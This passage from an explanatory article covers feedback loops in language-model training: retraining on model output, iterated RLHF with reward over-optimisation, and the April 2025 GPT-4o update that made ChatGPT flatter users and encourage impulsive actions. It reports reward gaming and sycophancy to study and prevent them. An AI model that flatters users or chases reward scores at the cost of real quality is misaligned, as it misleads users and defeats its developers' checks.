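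### Adding fresh data

Developers can also keep collecting new human text. Hardt analyses this case with the same reasoning as his stable-signal theorem for predictors, treating human text as the signal. Let P* be the distribution of human text and P_t the model's distribution after t rounds. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model, the rest is fresh and older data are discarded, exact retraining gives

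P_{t+1} − P* = λ(P_t − P*).

With 10 per cent fresh data, λ is 0.9 and about 12 per cent of the initial error remains after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰). The error can still approach zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. It does so when the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, but when the share is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value.

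Keeping all past data makes the correction much slower. The current model matches the pool it trained on, so adding its output leaves the pool's proportions unchanged. Only fresh text changes them, and each fresh batch is a smaller share of the growing pool. If 10 per cent of every addition is fresh, the error falls slowly, roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. When each round adds as much data as the initial pool held, about 77 per cent of the error remains after 20 rounds, and halving that remainder takes roughly 1,000 times as many rounds.

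This result is compatible with the advice to keep old data because the two start from different problems. Gerstgrasser and colleagues begin with good data, and keeping them limits the noise that later models add. Keeping the training data of a flawed model, which is Hardt's starting point, preserves the flaw. A developer who can tell which old data are reliable should keep those and discard the rest.

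Hardt also assumes unlimited samples, so a model trained only on its own output never changes, and rare phrases can't disappear by chance. Results showing model collapse depend on finite samples, which add new noise in every round, as they do in Kabra and Patel's analysis of ordinary retraining.

Researchers do not yet know how much fresh data a large language model needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model trained on 90 per cent fresh data remained stable, but the data were artificial points in ten dimensions, so the figure is not a guide for text.

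### Reward models and the answers they select

The second loop arises because developers can't ask people to judge every answer a language model gives during training. Instead, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

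If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73 per cent. The developer then trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in most of the original comparisons, because the short ones left things out. The reward model may learn to give long answers high scores, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any people compared. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality improves for a time and then often declines.

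Even if people's preferences stay the same, the answers change, so the reward model faces a covariate shift that its own scores caused. Importance weights can't correct it when the old comparisons contain nothing like the new answers. Developers therefore repeat the process:

1. Generate pairs of answers with the current language model.
2. Ask people which answer in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, with or without the old ones.
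4. Train the language model against the new reward model.
5. Return to step 1.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe retraining their language models and reward models about once a week on data the models had helped shape. Their reward models had been unreliable for high-scoring answers, which were scarce in the early data.

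### What repeated reward-model training improves

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this procedure on a 410-million-parameter language model. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models to predict its choices. They varied three parts of the process.

| Part of the process | Options | Result |
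|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training | Newest, all, or a fixed-size sample from every round | Using all comparisons worked best |
| Reward model | Newest, a combination of all scores, or averaged parameters | Little difference between small models; combining scores worked better with larger ones |
| Starting point for the language model | Original model, latest model, or a point between them | The original model was the most reliable |

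Every method of combining comparisons did much better than a single round. After one round, pushing the language model far from its starting point made true scores negative, but after four rounds they stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation.

Using all the comparisons makes sense because the judge's preferences didn't change, so old choices were still valid. But by the fourth round, this also meant training on four times as much data as using only the newest comparisons. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons, so most of the benefit probably came from the amount of data.

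Restarting from the original language model discards both useful training and unwanted behaviour the model has learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, the language model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model was newer.

More frequent updates can greatly reduce the human effort that training requires. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several update schedules at Google DeepMind, using a language model with 9 billion parameters. One method collected all the comparisons before training, another retrained from scratch after every 25,600, and a third updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64. The best method also updated after every 64, but requested judgments on the pairs for which the reward model's prediction was least certain. With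 fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the performance that the first method reached with 200,000.

Earlier methods that updated continually improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They also predict, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. A larger model simulated the human choices and also judged the final answers, so the experiment can't show whether the method would exploit mistakes that real judges make.

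Frequent updates can also damage the reward model. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple continual updates drove a reward model's accuracy towards chance, and the language model ended up worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates avoided this.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) explains how retraining can reinforce a reward model's errors. The language model's answers determine the reward model's next training data, but standard training ignores this effect, just as ordinary retraining ignores borrowers' responses. In the paper's simulations, the problem was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Such a model has to compromise between different kinds of answers, and the language model determines which kinds appear most often in the reward model's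 training data.

Their remedy gives the language model less credit for answers that the reward model overrates. The exact correction requires knowing the true preferences, so they also propose estimating it from how the reward model's scores changed at its last update. If an answer's score fell from 5 to 3 after new comparisons, the old score was probably too high, and the language model should get less credit for similar answers.

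They tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Another model judged its answers to 817 questions:

| Correction | Better than standard training | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the simulated preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 |

Only the second version is practical, and its advantage is small. It won 52.5 per cent of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Gauthier and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

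### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In the third loop, users rate a deployed model's answers and the developer trains the next version on those ratings. The new version changes the answers that users see and rate next. *LLM-Auction* (2025) proposes such a system for advertising. The system deploys a language model, updates a reward model from user feedback, trains the language model on the new rewards and repeats. This is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the answers change.

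In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to that account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

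OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score it 2 points below. Training on a weighted average of the two favours flattery once user ratings have more than a third of the weight.

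This account shows that OpenAI used feedback on its models to train a new one that was too agreeable, but not that a loop grew stronger over several rounds. Such a loop would require the sycophantic version to change later ratings, and those ratings to make the next version more sycophantic. That could happen if people who dislike flattery stop using the product. If 60 of 100 raters prefer flattering answers and 20 of the others leave, the share who prefer flattery rises from 60 to 75 per cent without anyone changing their mind. OpenAI reported no such change, and it withdrew the update before another full round of training could have shown one.

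OpenAI could detect a feedback loop by keeping some users on an older version and later asking both groups to rate the same answers. If users of the newer version had come to rate flattery more highly, either because their tastes had changed or because different people had kept using it, later training on their ratings would reinforce the shift.

### Checking the outside signal

Each loop needs some information that the model did not produce, and the developer needs a way to check its quality.

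| Loop | Information from outside | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Original data and new human writing | Records of where the text came from, and tests on trusted human text |
| Reward model | New human comparisons | Agreement between judges, and expert review of a sample |
| User feedback | Users' ratings | Expert review, tests for specific faults, and a holdout |

For published text, the main difficulty is knowing how much of it people wrote. If a developer believes that 10 per cent of its data are fresh but a model wrote half of that portion, only 5 per cent are fresh. In Hardt's calculation, 36 per cent of the initial error would then remain after 20 rounds, instead of 12 per cent. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated.

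New comparisons help a reward model only if the judges can recognise better answers. If they consistently mistake confidence for accuracy, more comparisons will train the reward model to make the same mistake. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as answers get more complex, and suggest having AI systems help, for example by giving reasons that a person can check. But if those reasons come from the model in training, the judgments are less independent of it.

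Some methods don't need new human judgments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes a self-supervised method that improves the reward model using the language model's latest answers. This may make the scores more consistent, but it can't correct a wrongly learned preference that both the scores and the answers reflect.

User ratings are plentiful, but they measure whether people liked an answer, which may not match how accurate or useful it was. Randomised comparisons can have the same problem if they also measure what users like, as the GPT-4o update suggests. To check for this, a developer can have experts grade a random sample of rated answers without seeing the ratings. If users gave a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of the flattering but wrong answers and only 60 per cent of the correct but unwelcome ones, the developer would know to give the ratings less weight in training.
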